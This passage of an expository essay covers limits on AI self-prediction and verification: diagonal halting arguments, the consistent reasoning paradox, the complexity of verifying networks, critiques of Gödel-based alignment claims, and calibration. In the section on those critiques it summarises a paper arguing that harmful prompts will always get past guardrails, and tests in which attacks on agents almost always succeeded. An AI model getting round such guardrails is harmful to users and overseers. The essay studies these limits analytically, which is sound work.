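Unlike Anna, who could not defy a forecast in a sealed envelope, *G* can defy its forecast because it contains *A*'s code and computes the forecast itself. Adding one line to *A* that outputs "well-behaved" for this particular *G* creates a new system that gets *G* right. But the new system fails on its own version of *G*, which contains the new system's code.

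### Allowing the system some error

Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a system that may sometimes be wrong, and replace accuracy with a form of calibration. If the system outputs "halts" for some program with a probability *p* above zero, then the program's own probability of halting must be within 0.25 of *p*. The same goes for "does not halt". Here *p* is how often the system would give that answer if someone ran it on the same program many times, not a level of confidence that the system states. Unlike ordinary calibration, this condition applies to every program separately.

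According to their theorem, every such system that always gives an output has a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99, but on which the system always abstains. This program runs the system on the program's own code again and again, comparing the results with tosses of a fair coin, to find out whether *p* is above or below one half. It uses a statistical procedure that has at most a 1 percent chance of picking the wrong side. If the program concludes that *p* is above one half, it runs forever, and if it concludes that *p* is below, it stops. There are four cases:

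- If *p* is above 0.5, the program halts with a probability of at most 0.01.
- If *p* is exactly 0.5, there is no difference to find and the procedure will probably never finish. The program halts with a probability of at most 0.1.
- If *p* is below 0.5 but above zero, the program halts with a probability of at least 0.99.
- If *p* is zero, the program again halts with a probability of at least 0.99.

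In the first three cases *p* is off by more than 0.25, so a calibrated system must have *p* equal to zero. A logical inductor could handle a similar sentence by moving its probability to the borderline, but that doesn't work here because the program usually runs forever at exactly 0.5.

The proof shows that the system never outputs "halts", but not that it always abstains. The tolerance of 0.25 allows the system to output "does not halt" about a quarter of the time, even for a program that is almost certain to halt. Even so, the system can never give the right answer about this program, which is the main point.

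### What the argument shows about people and machines

The users' proof that *G* stops assumes that *A* is accurate. Without that assumption, they can prove only that if *A* is accurate, then *G* is well-behaved. *A* may be able to prove this too, since the argument takes only a few lines. Because the users trust *A*, they conclude that *G* is well-behaved. If *A* drew the same conclusion and output "well-behaved", its output would be false. Similarly, by Gödel's second theorem, a theory that proved its own consistency would be inconsistent.

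A different program that assumes *A* is accurate would also judge *G* correctly, for the same reason as the users. A person can be in *A*'s position too. If Anna never asserts the sentence "Anna will never assert this sentence", it is true and everybody else can say so, but Anna would make it false by asserting it.

Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from an argument by John Lucas and Roger Penrose, who held that people can see the truth of statements that a given machine cannot prove, and that human insight therefore goes beyond what any machine can do. A common objection is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound either. Panigrahy and Sharan claim only that there is a gap between an accurate system and the people who trust it.

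Even this gap depends on what counts as a "provably correct solution". Users who trust *A* because it has done well in tests have good reason to believe that *G* stops, but most mathematicians would not call that a proof. Suppose we required a full proof from axioms that *A* also uses, and that *A* eventually outputs every verdict it can prove from them. If the axioms proved that *A* is accurate, *A* would eventually prove that *G* is well-behaved and output that verdict, which would be false. So if *A* is accurate, the axioms cannot prove that *G* is well-behaved, and the users have no advantage over *A* on this program.

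A sound system cannot rely on its own soundness when it judges a program that acts on its verdict, but its users can. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that the system might still solve a vast number of interesting instances. They also suggest, more speculatively, that programs that call the system judging them may not be implausible once systems have general-purpose abilities. Programs commonly call language models, but much less commonly query a model about themselves and then do the opposite of what it predicts.

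### The consistent reasoning paradox

*G* is hard for *A* because of what it does with *A*'s verdict. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, found a limit that involves simple arithmetic and different ways of wording the same problem. They call a program a consistent reasoner if it always gives an output and, whenever it is correct on one wording of a problem, it is correct on every equivalent wording. (If it may abstain, it may do so on some wordings.)

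In their main example, Jen needs a total dose of 1 from two chemotherapy treatments, which deliver *a*₁ and *a*₂ per second. The task is to find the treatment times, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that minimise the total time *x*₁ + *x*₂ subject to *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ = 1, where neither time is negative. The best plan is to use only the faster treatment. If *a*₁ is 1/10 and *a*₂ is 1/2, the second treatment alone takes 2 seconds, while the first alone would take 10.

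The best plan changes abruptly when one rate overtakes the other. Suppose *a*₁ is 1/2. If *a*₂ is slightly lower, the only best plan is 2 seconds of the first treatment and none of the second. If *a*₂ is slightly higher, the only best plan is just under 2 seconds of the second treatment and none of the first. If the rates are equal, any way Jen divides the 2 seconds between the treatments is a best plan.

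This causes no difficulty if the question gives the rates as ordinary fractions. But Bastounis and colleagues also allow a question to specify a rate by a program. Following Turing, they require the program to output, for every whole number *n*, a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the rate. Many different programs can specify the same number, just as 1 and 0.999... are two ways of writing the same number. Questions that use different programs for the same rates count as equivalent wordings.

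A natural method is to compute both rates more and more precisely until they differ by more than the possible error, then choose the faster treatment. This eventually works if the rates differ at all. If they are equal, the method never stops, because a difference could still appear later, however long the approximations have agreed. Stopping early and guessing is risky. Any plan that takes 2 seconds is correct if the rates are equal, but only one plan is best if they differ even slightly. An answer counts as correct if it is within 0.1 of a best plan, so choosing the wrong treatment is an error however small the difference between the rates.

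The first of the paradox's five parts is a positive result. For any choice of one wording per problem in the collection, some program answers all the chosen questions correctly. On other wordings it may run forever, but it never gives a wrong answer. Only one of the chosen questions has equal rates, so the program stores that question with a correct answer and uses the comparison method for everything else. This proves that the program exists but doesn't provide a way to find it, since one would have to know which question to store.

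By part II, any program that answers every wording makes infinitely many errors. The proof is a diagonal argument in which the programs that specify the rates take Anna's role. They give approximations of 1/2 for both rates while they simulate the AI on the question in which they appear. Suppose the AI finishes after *t* steps. If it answers that only the second treatment should be used, the programs set the second rate to 1/2 − 4⁻ᵗ, which makes the first treatment better. If it gives any other answer, they lower the first rate by the same amount, which makes the second treatment better. The change is small enough to be consistent with all the approximations given up to that point. Reading all of the question's code doesn't help the AI, because what the code does depends on the AI's answer. If the AI failed on only finitely many questions, someone could add the correct answers to its code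 and get a program that never fails, which the argument rules out.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) takes the paradox as a reason to reward models for abstaining, but does not apply the theorem directly to language models because it does not claim that current models reason consistently. This caution is sensible, but inconsistency would not exempt a model from part II. In Bastounis and colleagues' formal statement, every program that accepts all the wordings fails on infinitely many of them, whether or not it reasons consistently. A consistent reasoner also cannot be correct on even one wording of every problem, though a program that accepts fewer wordings can be.

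### Why checking can be harder than solving

Someone who knows the correct answer to a yes-or-no question can immediately tell whether another answer is right. This is not true when a question may have several correct answers. Suppose the AI recommends 2 seconds of the first treatment and a perfectly reliable source recommends 2 seconds of the second. The AI is also right if the rates are equal, but wrong if they differ. A checker therefore has to know whether the rates are equal, which the source's recommendation does not show.

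Part III makes this precise. If an AI always gives plausible answers to these questions, no checker that always stops can tell in every case whether the AI's answer is correct, even if the checker is given a correct answer for comparison. In this sense, detecting errors is harder than solving the problem, which requires only a correct answer. Having several correct answers doesn't by itself make a question hard to check. For example, "Name a prime number" has infinitely many correct answers, and a program can easily check any of them.

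Bastounis and colleagues show that no checker that tosses coins can have a better than even chance of being right on every question. If one did, a program without randomness could work through every possible sequence of coin tosses in order of length, adding up the probabilities of those that lead to "correct" and, separately, of those that lead to "wrong". The total for the right verdict, and only that total, would eventually exceed one half. The program would then be a perfect checker without randomness, which cannot exist.

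The theorem by Bastounis and colleagues implies that for every checker there is at least one question on which its chance of being right is no more than one half. The checker could still be right on 99.9 percent of the questions anyone asks. This is narrower than their summary, which says that an AI cannot be "almost sure" and that a checker either knows with complete certainty or is no better than a coin toss. The probability in the theorem comes from the checker's own random choices on a fixed question, so the theorem does not prevent a system from attaching 95 percent confidence to each of many answers and being right about 95 percent of the time.

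Part IV concerns explanations, which Bastounis and colleagues define as proofs from the standard axioms of set theory. They describe a program that correctly answers every question in a certain set, which contains one wording of each problem, but one of its answers cannot be proved correct. In that question the two rates are equal, but the axioms neither prove nor disprove this. The program recommends 1 second of each treatment, which is right only if the rates are equal. Such a question must exist, assuming that the axioms do not prove certain kinds of false statement. If equality could be proved whenever the rates were equal, a program could search for a proof while checking the approximations for a difference, and one of the two searches would always succeed. The program could then answer every wording correctly, which would contradict part II.

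### Knowing when to give up

Part V shows how abstaining restores soundness. Given a question and a time limit, the program compares the rates with increasing precision. If it finds a difference in time, it answers "I know" and gives the best plan with a proof. Otherwise it answers "I don't know". It is never wrong, and it solves every question that has a unique best plan if the time limit is long enough. If the rates are equal, it answers "I don't know" whatever the time limit. Only one problem in the collection has equal rates, but that problem can be worded in infinitely many ways.

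Without the time limit, no sound program can answer every question that has a unique best plan and abstain on the rest. Such a program would reveal whether the rates are equal, and anyone could answer every wording correctly by using its answer when it gives one and picking any plan that takes 2 seconds when it abstains. So when the program in part V stops after an hour without an answer, the user can't always find out whether another hour would have been enough. The halting problem has the same asymmetry. Anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but no general method can confirm that a program will never stop.

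A sound program eventually answers some questions and always abstains on the rest. Bastounis and colleagues call this division the program's "I don't know" function. For any sound program, a procedure can confirm that the program will answer a question by giving it more and more time. In the dosage example, no procedure can also identify every question on which the program will always abstain. The program can therefore act safely at its competence limit even though it cannot determine exactly where that limit is.

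### How ordinary are these questions?

Bastounis and colleagues argue that problems like Jen's occur throughout science and everyday life. Choosing the faster of two treatments is an ordinary task, but the difficult questions are unusual in two ways. First, they specify the rates by programs that have to run before anyone knows the numbers, whereas a hospital would write the rates as decimals, which are easy to compare. Second, the questions on which an AI is guaranteed to fail contain the AI's own code, or at least the part that handles arithmetic. Such a question, written for the programming language MATLAB, is at most about 3,300 characters longer than that code.

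Bastounis and colleagues also tried dosage questions on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in 2024, and each chatbot got one right and another wrong. The developers keep the chatbots' code secret, so the questions cannot have contained it, and these were ordinary mistakes rather than the failures that the theorem guarantees.

The result also depends on what counts as an error. When the rates are nearly equal, the wrong treatment takes only slightly longer than the right one. Suppose the faster rate is 1/2, and a program knows both rates to within 0.01 and picks the one that looks higher. The true rate of its choice is at least 0.48, so the treatment takes less than 2.1 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for the best plan. If any plan within a tenth of a second of the shortest time counts as correct, which would presumably satisfy Jen, this program is always right and never has to abstain.

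In other cases the choice itself matters, as when officials have to decide who won a race. They fix the precision of the timing and declare a tie if the camera shows no difference. This replaces a question about the exact times, which no one may ever be able to answer, with one about the measured times, which can always be answered. A system that reports "too close to call at this precision" does something similar.

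Bastounis and colleagues anticipate the objection that an AI could refuse very long questions. They reply that a person with a scrollbar can find the last digit of 000...01 however long the string is, so an AI that matched human abilities could not have a fixed limit on question length. But a person can find the last digit without reading the rest of the string, whereas to answer one of the guaranteed failure questions, the AI would have to understand a program that contains a copy of its own code for arithmetic.

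## Do the undecidability theorems apply to a finite trained network?

The theorems about halting and about Jen's dosage questions allow programs and questions of any length, and any amount of running time. A trained language model is much more limited. Its parameters are fixed after training, and its arithmetic keeps only a fixed number of digits (its precision). It can take in only a limited number of tokens (words and word fragments) at a time, and this limit is called its context window.

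Such a network has finitely many possible inputs, so a finite table could describe everything it does by listing the probability of every possible next token for each input. Anyone with the table could answer any question about the network's outputs that has a definite test, such as whether it ever gives a certain word a probability above one half. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) treats language models this way, as processes that move at random between finitely many states.

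Even the halting problem can be solved for a finite trained network. Suppose the model always picks the most probable token. If the same text fills its context window twice, it will loop forever. Only finitely many texts fit in the window, so the model must eventually either stop or loop, and a large enough computer can determine which. The diagonal argument would require the network to run this calculation on itself and then do the opposite of the result. It fails because the calculation needs a computer far bigger than the network.

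In practice, nobody could make the table. With 100,000 possible tokens and 1,000 positions there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of the inputs are gibberish, and *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of meaningful ones from how many tokens can sensibly follow a given text. If only ten tokens could follow each text, about 10¹⁰⁰⁴ inputs would remain. The table would also list the network's answers without marking which are right, so it would include a reply about Maria Keller's birthday but wouldn't show whether the date was correct.

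### How hard is checking?

For finite systems, the useful question is how much computation a check takes. Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if a fast method can confirm a "yes" when given the right hint. The hardest questions in this class are called NP-complete. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

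Verifying even a simple kind of neural network is NP-complete. In a ReLU network, each neuron calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if it is negative. The problem is to decide whether any input within certain limits leads to an output within certain other limits, which might describe a dangerous mistake. The inputs are real numbers, so no table could list them all. But *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) explains why a "yes" is still easy to confirm. Once someone specifies which neurons output zero, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and these can be solved quickly. Without that information, a network of 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations to try.

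*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) sets out the proof that the problem is as hard as any in NP. The proof starts from a standard NP-complete puzzle, which is to find out whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list. A typical condition is "*X*₁ or *X*₂ or *X*₃". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a network can test this condition by calculating 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ − *x*₃), which is 0 if all three variables are 0 and 1 otherwise. Conditions that contain "not" need only a small change. The results for *k* conditions add up to *k* exactly when all of them hold. A fast way to find out whether the network can output *k* would therefore also be a fast way to solve the puzzle.

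This works only if the inputs are 0 or 1, which the network can also test, because ReLU(*x* − ½) + ReLU(½ − *x*) − ½ is zero only for those two values. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) reports a gap here in the original proofs, which allowed fractional inputs that did not correspond to any choice of true and false, although their conclusion was correct.

Proving that a network never makes a mistake is the opposite problem, which Bollig classes as coNP-complete. One bad input proves that a network can fail, but no known method gives a short proof for every network that never fails.

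Fixed precision makes verification decidable (some procedure always gives the right answer) but not easy. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) reports that for networks with rounded arithmetic, checking conditions on individual bits is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. That class probably includes much harder problems than NP does.

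Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions in a text. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied a type of transformer that reads a text and accepts or rejects it, as a spam filter does. They asked whether a procedure can determine if such a transformer accepts any text at all. The answer depends on the limits:

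- With texts of any length and exact arithmetic, the problem is undecidable. It remains undecidable if the precision grows slowly with the length of the text.
- With a maximum length, it is decidable. It is NP-complete if the problem states the maximum as a row of marks, one per token. If it uses ordinary digits, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, because a few digits can stand for a very long text.
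- With fixed precision and texts of any length, it is decidable but NEXPTIME-hard.

No fast method can solve every case of a NEXPTIME-hard problem, and this is a proven fact that does not depend on any conjecture.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, found even higher computational complexity for transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other. A transformer of this kind whose size is polynomial in *N* can count up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, which is 2¹⁰²⁴ for *N* = 10. The shortest text that it accepts may therefore be too long for any real context window, so this result matters less for deployed models than the results for texts of limited length.

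These are all worst-case results about how difficulty grows with size, so they do not establish how hard it is to verify a particular trained network. They also apply only to methods that always return an answer. Sälzer and colleagues note that existing verification methods for transformers do not meet this condition.

### Predicting a long run in a short time

Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a theorem for systems with limited time. It concerns whether a given program stops within *T* steps. Running the program for *T* steps always gives the answer, but a sound system cannot always get it much faster.

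The proof uses a program *R* that runs the system on the question of whether *R* itself will stop within *T* steps. If the system answers "no", *R* stops immediately. Otherwise *R* runs forever. Suppose *T* is a trillion and the system answers "no" after a billion steps. *R* then stops well within the limit, so the answer is wrong. "Yes" would also be wrong, because *R* would run forever. A sound system that runs for less than about *T* steps therefore has to abstain.

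As with the earlier program *G*, people who trust the system can prove in a few lines that *R* will not stop in time, because *R* could stop only after the system answered "no", and they assume that answer would be true. The proof is just as short however large *T* is. The system itself can truthfully answer "no" if it takes more than *T* steps to do so, because the deadline will have passed before *R* stops.

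The same result holds for route-finding. A short program can describe a maze of *T* rooms by listing the rooms that any given room leads to. For some such mazes, there is a short proof that no route leads from the start to the exit, but the system must abstain unless it runs for nearly *T* steps.

This theorem doesn't require unlimited memory or time, so it can apply to a real model with a time limit if the model is sound and deterministic. The program *R* must also consult the same model and act against its answer. A large model's parameters would not fit in its own context window, but *R* could call the model over the internet with a few lines of code. On ordinary tasks, where nothing reacts to the forecast, a model may still predict the result of a long run with little computation.

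### Memory, tools and long runs

A single transformer with fixed precision is much less powerful than a general-purpose computer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) places it in the complexity class AC⁰, even if it first writes out a short chain of reasoning. This class does not include the problem of determining whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones.

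In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that such a transformer cannot evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, no matter how many intermediate steps it writes out. In the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., each extra term changes the answer. But rounding eventually makes the transformer's representation of positions repeat, and the weight it gives to individual tokens can shrink to zero, so it cannot tell all these sums apart.

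Exact arithmetic would not entirely solve this. Qiao and colleagues show that in a transformer with *L* layers and an input of *n* tokens, changing any one token except the last alters the output by at most a constant times (ln *n*)ᴸ⁻¹/*n*. This bound approaches zero as *n* grows, so on very long inputs the transformer cannot keep a clear margin between the right token and the next best one.

An agent can do more, because it calls a model repeatedly, stores notes and runs other programs. Qiao and colleagues combine fixed-precision transformers with a memory, simple tools and a loop. They prove that for every Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory), some agent of this kind does the same computation. Schuurmans had already shown in 2023 that language models with external memory can carry out any computation.

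Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program written into their memory. An agent that can simulate a universal machine is a single system with fixed parameters, yet no procedure can determine for every input whether it will finish. However long it runs, the agent needs unlimited memory outside its context window to do this, because a model that sees only its context window must eventually stop or repeat itself.

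A real agent's memory is also finite, so in principle a table could describe the agent too. But one terabyte of storage can be in 2 to the power of eight trillion states. A laptop could also be described by a finite table, but programmers don't treat it as one, and Turing's theory is usually the better guide to both laptops and agents. As with any program, a time limit guarantees that the agent stops, but it leaves some tasks unfinished.

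### From Gödel and Rice to conclusions about AI

Several recent papers use Gödel's or Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can verify advanced AI. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that checking one fixed finite system is decidable, though it may take far too long. The paper therefore uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which states that no program can determine, for every statement in a certain logical language, whether the statement is true in all finite structures, however large.

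Gumbau Mezquita interprets these structures as all the hardware configurations on which an AI system might run. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't apply to a trained model. A company that deploys one needs a guarantee for the hardware it has, or at most for all hardware up to some size, and any fixed limit on size makes the question decidable.

The paper also considers systems that rewrite themselves. Rice's theorem implies that, for certain ways of updating programs, no procedure can determine for every program whether an update will preserve its safety. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that certification can last only if the system stops changing what it computes.

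A small example shows that this does not follow. Suppose a program is safe if it always outputs a number no higher than 100. Each update adds 1 to any output below 50, turns 50 into 0, and turns anything higher into 101. A program that starts by always outputting 0 will change forever, and we can easily prove that it will stay safe. The same updates would make a program that always outputs 60 unsafe. Rice's theorem does not rule out such proofs about individual programs.

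*The Relativity of AGI* makes a similar leap when it calls self-improvement "ill-posed" if a system has to certify its own generality or that of its successor. Its use of Rice's theorem is also a problem, because the theorem's proof needs programs that may run forever, while the paper defines AGI for agents with a limited budget. If the budget limits the number of steps, a certifier can run an agent on a task until its time is up.

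With finitely many tasks, the certifier could calculate the agent's average score exactly if it knew each task's probability. With infinitely many, it could still estimate the average to any desired accuracy. It would have difficulty only with agents whose average falls exactly on the pass mark, just as equal rates cause the difficulty in Jen's dosage problem. The paper's definition of AGI includes other conditions that may be harder to check, but Rice's theorem does not directly apply to agents with a limited number of steps.

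Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that some harmful prompts will get past any set of guardrails. The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem, which concerns the shortest program that outputs a given text. Suppose a checker could prove that no program of a million bits or less outputs a certain prohibited prompt. A short program could search through all prohibited prompts and proofs until it found such a proof, and then output that prompt. Writing the number one million takes only about 20 bits, so this program would be much shorter than a million bits, which contradicts what the checker proved.

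The checker therefore cannot prove certain true statements about how long a program must be to output a prompt. But a guardrail's task is to recognise prohibited prompts, which doesn't require proving these statements. Vassilev's own search assumes that a program can go through the prohibited prompts one by one, which requires recognising them. Some policies are also easy to enforce perfectly, such as blocking every prompt that contains the word "bomb". Vassilev also cites tests by Zou and colleagues (2025) in which attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded, and these tests support the practical warning much better than the theorem does.

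Brcic and Yampolskiy give an argument that depends on a system being finite. They define an agent as aware of a process if it observes the process and can predict it with a simpler model. They argue that no process can be aware of itself, because it would also have to be aware of that awareness, and so on, which would take infinite resources. They conclude that every agent has internal processes it is unaware of.

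Brcic and Yampolskiy call this a proof sketch, and it assumes that every level of awareness needs additional work. That assumption isn't obvious, since a finite description can refer to itself. Panigrahy and Sharan's program *G*, for example, can reproduce its own code. A weaker, more plausible claim is that a system cannot record every step of its work, including the recording itself, while it is working. But even if either claim were true, a system could still know its competence limit. People can know that they are bad at remembering names without observing how their memory works, and a model could similarly learn from its past results which kinds of questions it tends to get wrong.

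### Building systems that are easier to verify

Developers can also build a system they know how to verify. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, agree that no procedure can check an arbitrary model for alignment, which they treat as a condition on its outputs. They propose building models from a finite set of operations that provably satisfy the condition, and requiring every model to stop after finitely many steps. Programmers already do something similar when they use only loops that repeat a fixed number of times. The resulting program is certain to stop, so nobody has to solve the halting problem for it. A maximum reply length likewise ensures that a language model stops.

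Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting AI to finite machines that always stop makes each machine checkable but gives no guarantee that covers every machine the AI might become. This is a problem for a verifier that must judge any system it receives. Melo and colleagues avoid the problem by accepting only systems whose construction supplies a proof, which means rejecting many good systems that lack one.

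A proof of this kind also needs a precise statement of what the system should do. Bollig notes that some properties can be defined exactly, such as the requirement that small changes to an image should not completely change how a network classifies it. Defining which images show a dog is much harder, and anyone who could do it would probably not need the network.

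## Can a system be made to report its own uncertainty truthfully?

A system that states probabilities instead of answering yes or no can be honest about a question it cannot settle. No single outcome refutes a forecast of 30 percent, so judging such forecasts requires looking at many of them. The classic results concern a forecaster who states a probability of rain every evening and learns the next day whether it rained.

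### Certain of its own calibration

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a probability for every possible course of the weather and updates these probabilities as the days pass. It is coherent if no set of bets it considers fair is certain to lose money. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian forecaster is certain that it will be calibrated.

The theorem applies to any set of test days chosen using only what is known the evening before, including the forecast itself. The forecaster gives probability 1 to the claim that, if the set keeps growing, the gap between the proportion of rainy days in it and the average forecast will shrink to zero. Choosing the days with forecasts near 30 percent gives the ordinary test of calibration.

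The reason is that the forecaster's errors tend to cancel out. If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, each day's error is the outcome minus the forecast. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected error is zero every evening, because otherwise it would have made a different forecast. After *n* days the sum of the errors typically has a size of at most √*n*/2, so the average error shrinks towards zero.

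This argument uses only the forecaster's own probabilities, so it does not show that the forecaster is calibrated. In a comment published with the paper, Joseph Kadane gives the example of someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no others. This person is coherent and, by Dawid's theorem, certain of being calibrated, but will probably be proved wrong within days.

A coherent forecaster can remain confident despite bad results. Suppose that every evening it forecasts a 50 percent chance that the next day's maximum will exceed a temperature it names, and the maximum exceeds that temperature on 80 percent of days. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, these results are independent tosses of a fair coin, so it can only attribute them to extraordinarily bad luck. Dawid shows that correcting its next forecast because of this record would be incoherent. His theorem therefore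 prevents a coherent forecaster from doubting its own calibration. This is the reverse of the limit set by Löb's theorem, which prevents a theory from affirming its own soundness.

The theorem requires feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that a coherent forecaster who does not learn the earlier outcomes expects to be calibrated only under further conditions. Language models often answer one user's question without receiving feedback on whether their answers to others were right.

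Dawid was troubled by the theorem, because real forecasters are often miscalibrated and it seems unreasonable to give zero probability to something so common. He advised treating one's own probabilities like any statistical system, and changing or replacing them if they do badly. He admitted that this is incoherent and that the replacement might do no better.

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) objects to related theorems showing that Bayesians are certain their opinions will converge to the truth, arguing that these make "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory". In *Objectivity and Bias*, Belot applies the point to problems for which no method can guarantee convergence, and where some humility seems appropriate. *Pride and Probability* offers a partial defence. For several natural classes of problem, convergence is typical in a mathematical sense that does not depend on the forecaster's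 own probabilities, so the confidence is not misplaced. But every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which failure is typical.

Elga (2015) replies in *Bayesian humility* that the objection depends on countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities add up in the usual way. Bayesians who reject this rule may doubt that their opinions will ever converge, but they have little room for doubt about a long finite run. Even without the rule, a coherent forecaster must put the chance that its average error over 1,000 days exceeds 10 percentage points at less than one in a hundred million. Any good reason to doubt the forecaster has to come from someone who compares the forecasts with the weather and is prepared to replace the forecaster.

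### Weather that defies the forecast

Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever the weather did, but he didn't rule it out. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no coherent forecaster can be. The proof is a diagonal argument in which the weather takes Anna's role.

In a simple version, it rains whenever the forecast chance of rain is 50 percent or lower, and stays dry otherwise. Among days with the same forecast, it therefore rains on all of them or none of them, so the forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. This works against every forecaster that follows a fixed rule, whether or not it is Bayesian.

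Oakes's own version is milder. If the forecast is 50 percent or lower, the chance of rain is 50 percentage points higher than the forecast. If the forecast is above 50 percent, the chance of rain is 100 percent minus the forecast. No forecast equals the chance of rain it produces, but a forecaster who always says 51 percent is off by only two points.

Even in the harsher version, a forecaster could alternate between 50 and 51 percent, and it would rain on exactly half the days. If both forecasts were rounded to 50 percent, the forecaster would appear perfectly calibrated. Logical inductors rely on a similar tolerance when they assign probabilities that converge to 80 percent to their paradoxical sentences.

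Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), found a different way around the impossibility. They describe forecasting as a game against an opponent, Nature, who chooses the weather. If the forecaster has to follow a fixed rule, Nature can prevent it from being calibrated. But if the forecaster may choose its forecast partly at random, and Nature has to choose the weather without seeing the result of the draw, the forecaster can be calibrated whatever weather Nature chooses.

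Later proofs simplified the method. In one version, the forecaster divides the scale into bands, such as 0 to 10 percent and 10 to 20 percent, and records how often it has rained after announcing each one. If the frequency for some band lies within that band, the forecaster announces it. Otherwise every band has had either too much rain or too little. The lowest band cannot have had too little and the highest cannot have had too much, so some band with too much rain must sit directly below one with too little. The forecaster picks one of these two at random.

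Rain makes the record worse if the forecaster picked the lower band and better if the forecaster picked the higher one. Dry weather does the reverse. With the right odds of picking each band, the expected harm and benefit cancel out in both cases, so even weather chosen to spoil the record would not worsen it on average. Over time, for every band the forecaster keeps using, the frequency of rain settles within that band or very close to it.

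The random draw keeps the opponent from defying the forecast, as the sealed envelope kept Anna from defying hers. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe the usual opponent as one who sees everything the forecaster does except the draw. Against this opponent, the calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* over *T* days, which they prove is the best possible rate in general. The guarantee disappears if the opponent sees the announcement before acting, as the attacker who can query a spam filter does.

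### Calibration without knowledge

The band method uses no knowledge of meteorology, so passing a calibration test does not show that a forecaster has any. Foster and Hart (2023) give an example in which it rains every other day. A forecaster who alternates between 100 and 0 percent and is always right is perfectly calibrated, but so is one who says 50 percent every day.

A stricter test would catch the second forecaster by checking only the days that follow a rainy day, when it never rains. But in 2003 Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Rakesh Vohra showed that randomised forecasters can also pass every test that uses a computer program to choose which days to check. Such a forecaster would learn the alternating pattern from the record, but it could still start out knowing nothing about the weather.

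Economists care about this problem because clients who buy forecasts don't want to pay people who know nothing. In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023, revised September 2026) define expertise as the ability to acquire information and refine one's beliefs, rather than as initial knowledge. They show that, under this definition, contracts based on predictions can separate experts from non-experts.

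### Scoring rules that reward honesty

Developers need a score that they can calculate for each forecast and use in training. One choice is the quadratic or Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast *p* incurs a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if it rains and *p*² if it does not. If the true chance of rain is *q*, the expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

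The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only if *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who believes the chance is *q* therefore expects the best score from reporting *q*. A score with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule.

Some scores that look sensible are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, and the chance of rain is 70 percent. The expected penalty is 0.42 for an honest forecast of 70 percent but 0.30 for a forecast of 100 percent, so training with this score would teach a system to exaggerate its confidence.

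The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It penalises a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Developers use this score to pretrain language models to predict the next token of a text, which pushes a base model towards honest probabilities for tokens. These are not the same as probabilities that a statement is true, and how well calibrated the models are must be measured.

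A proper score still does not show why a forecast is uncertain. In the formula above, (*p* − *q*)² comes from the forecaster's ignorance and *q*(1 − *q*) from chance. The forecaster who says 50 percent every day when it rains every other day has the same average penalty, 0.25, as someone who says 50 percent about a fair coin, but the first penalty comes entirely from ignorance and the second entirely from chance.

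### A fair coin and an unknown coin

Suppose a system has to predict tosses of two coins. It knows that one is fair. The other comes from a factory that makes coins with every possible bias, from never landing heads to always landing heads, in equal numbers. Before the first toss, a truthful system would report a 50 percent probability of heads for both. It already knows all it can about the fair coin but could learn a lot about the factory coin from further tosses, so only its uncertainty about the factory coin's bias is epistemic.

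The system could express this with a second-order distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible bias. For the fair coin it would put all the weight on 50 percent, and for the factory coin it would spread the weight evenly. Several research groups have tried to train systems to report such distributions by choosing a suitable loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise.

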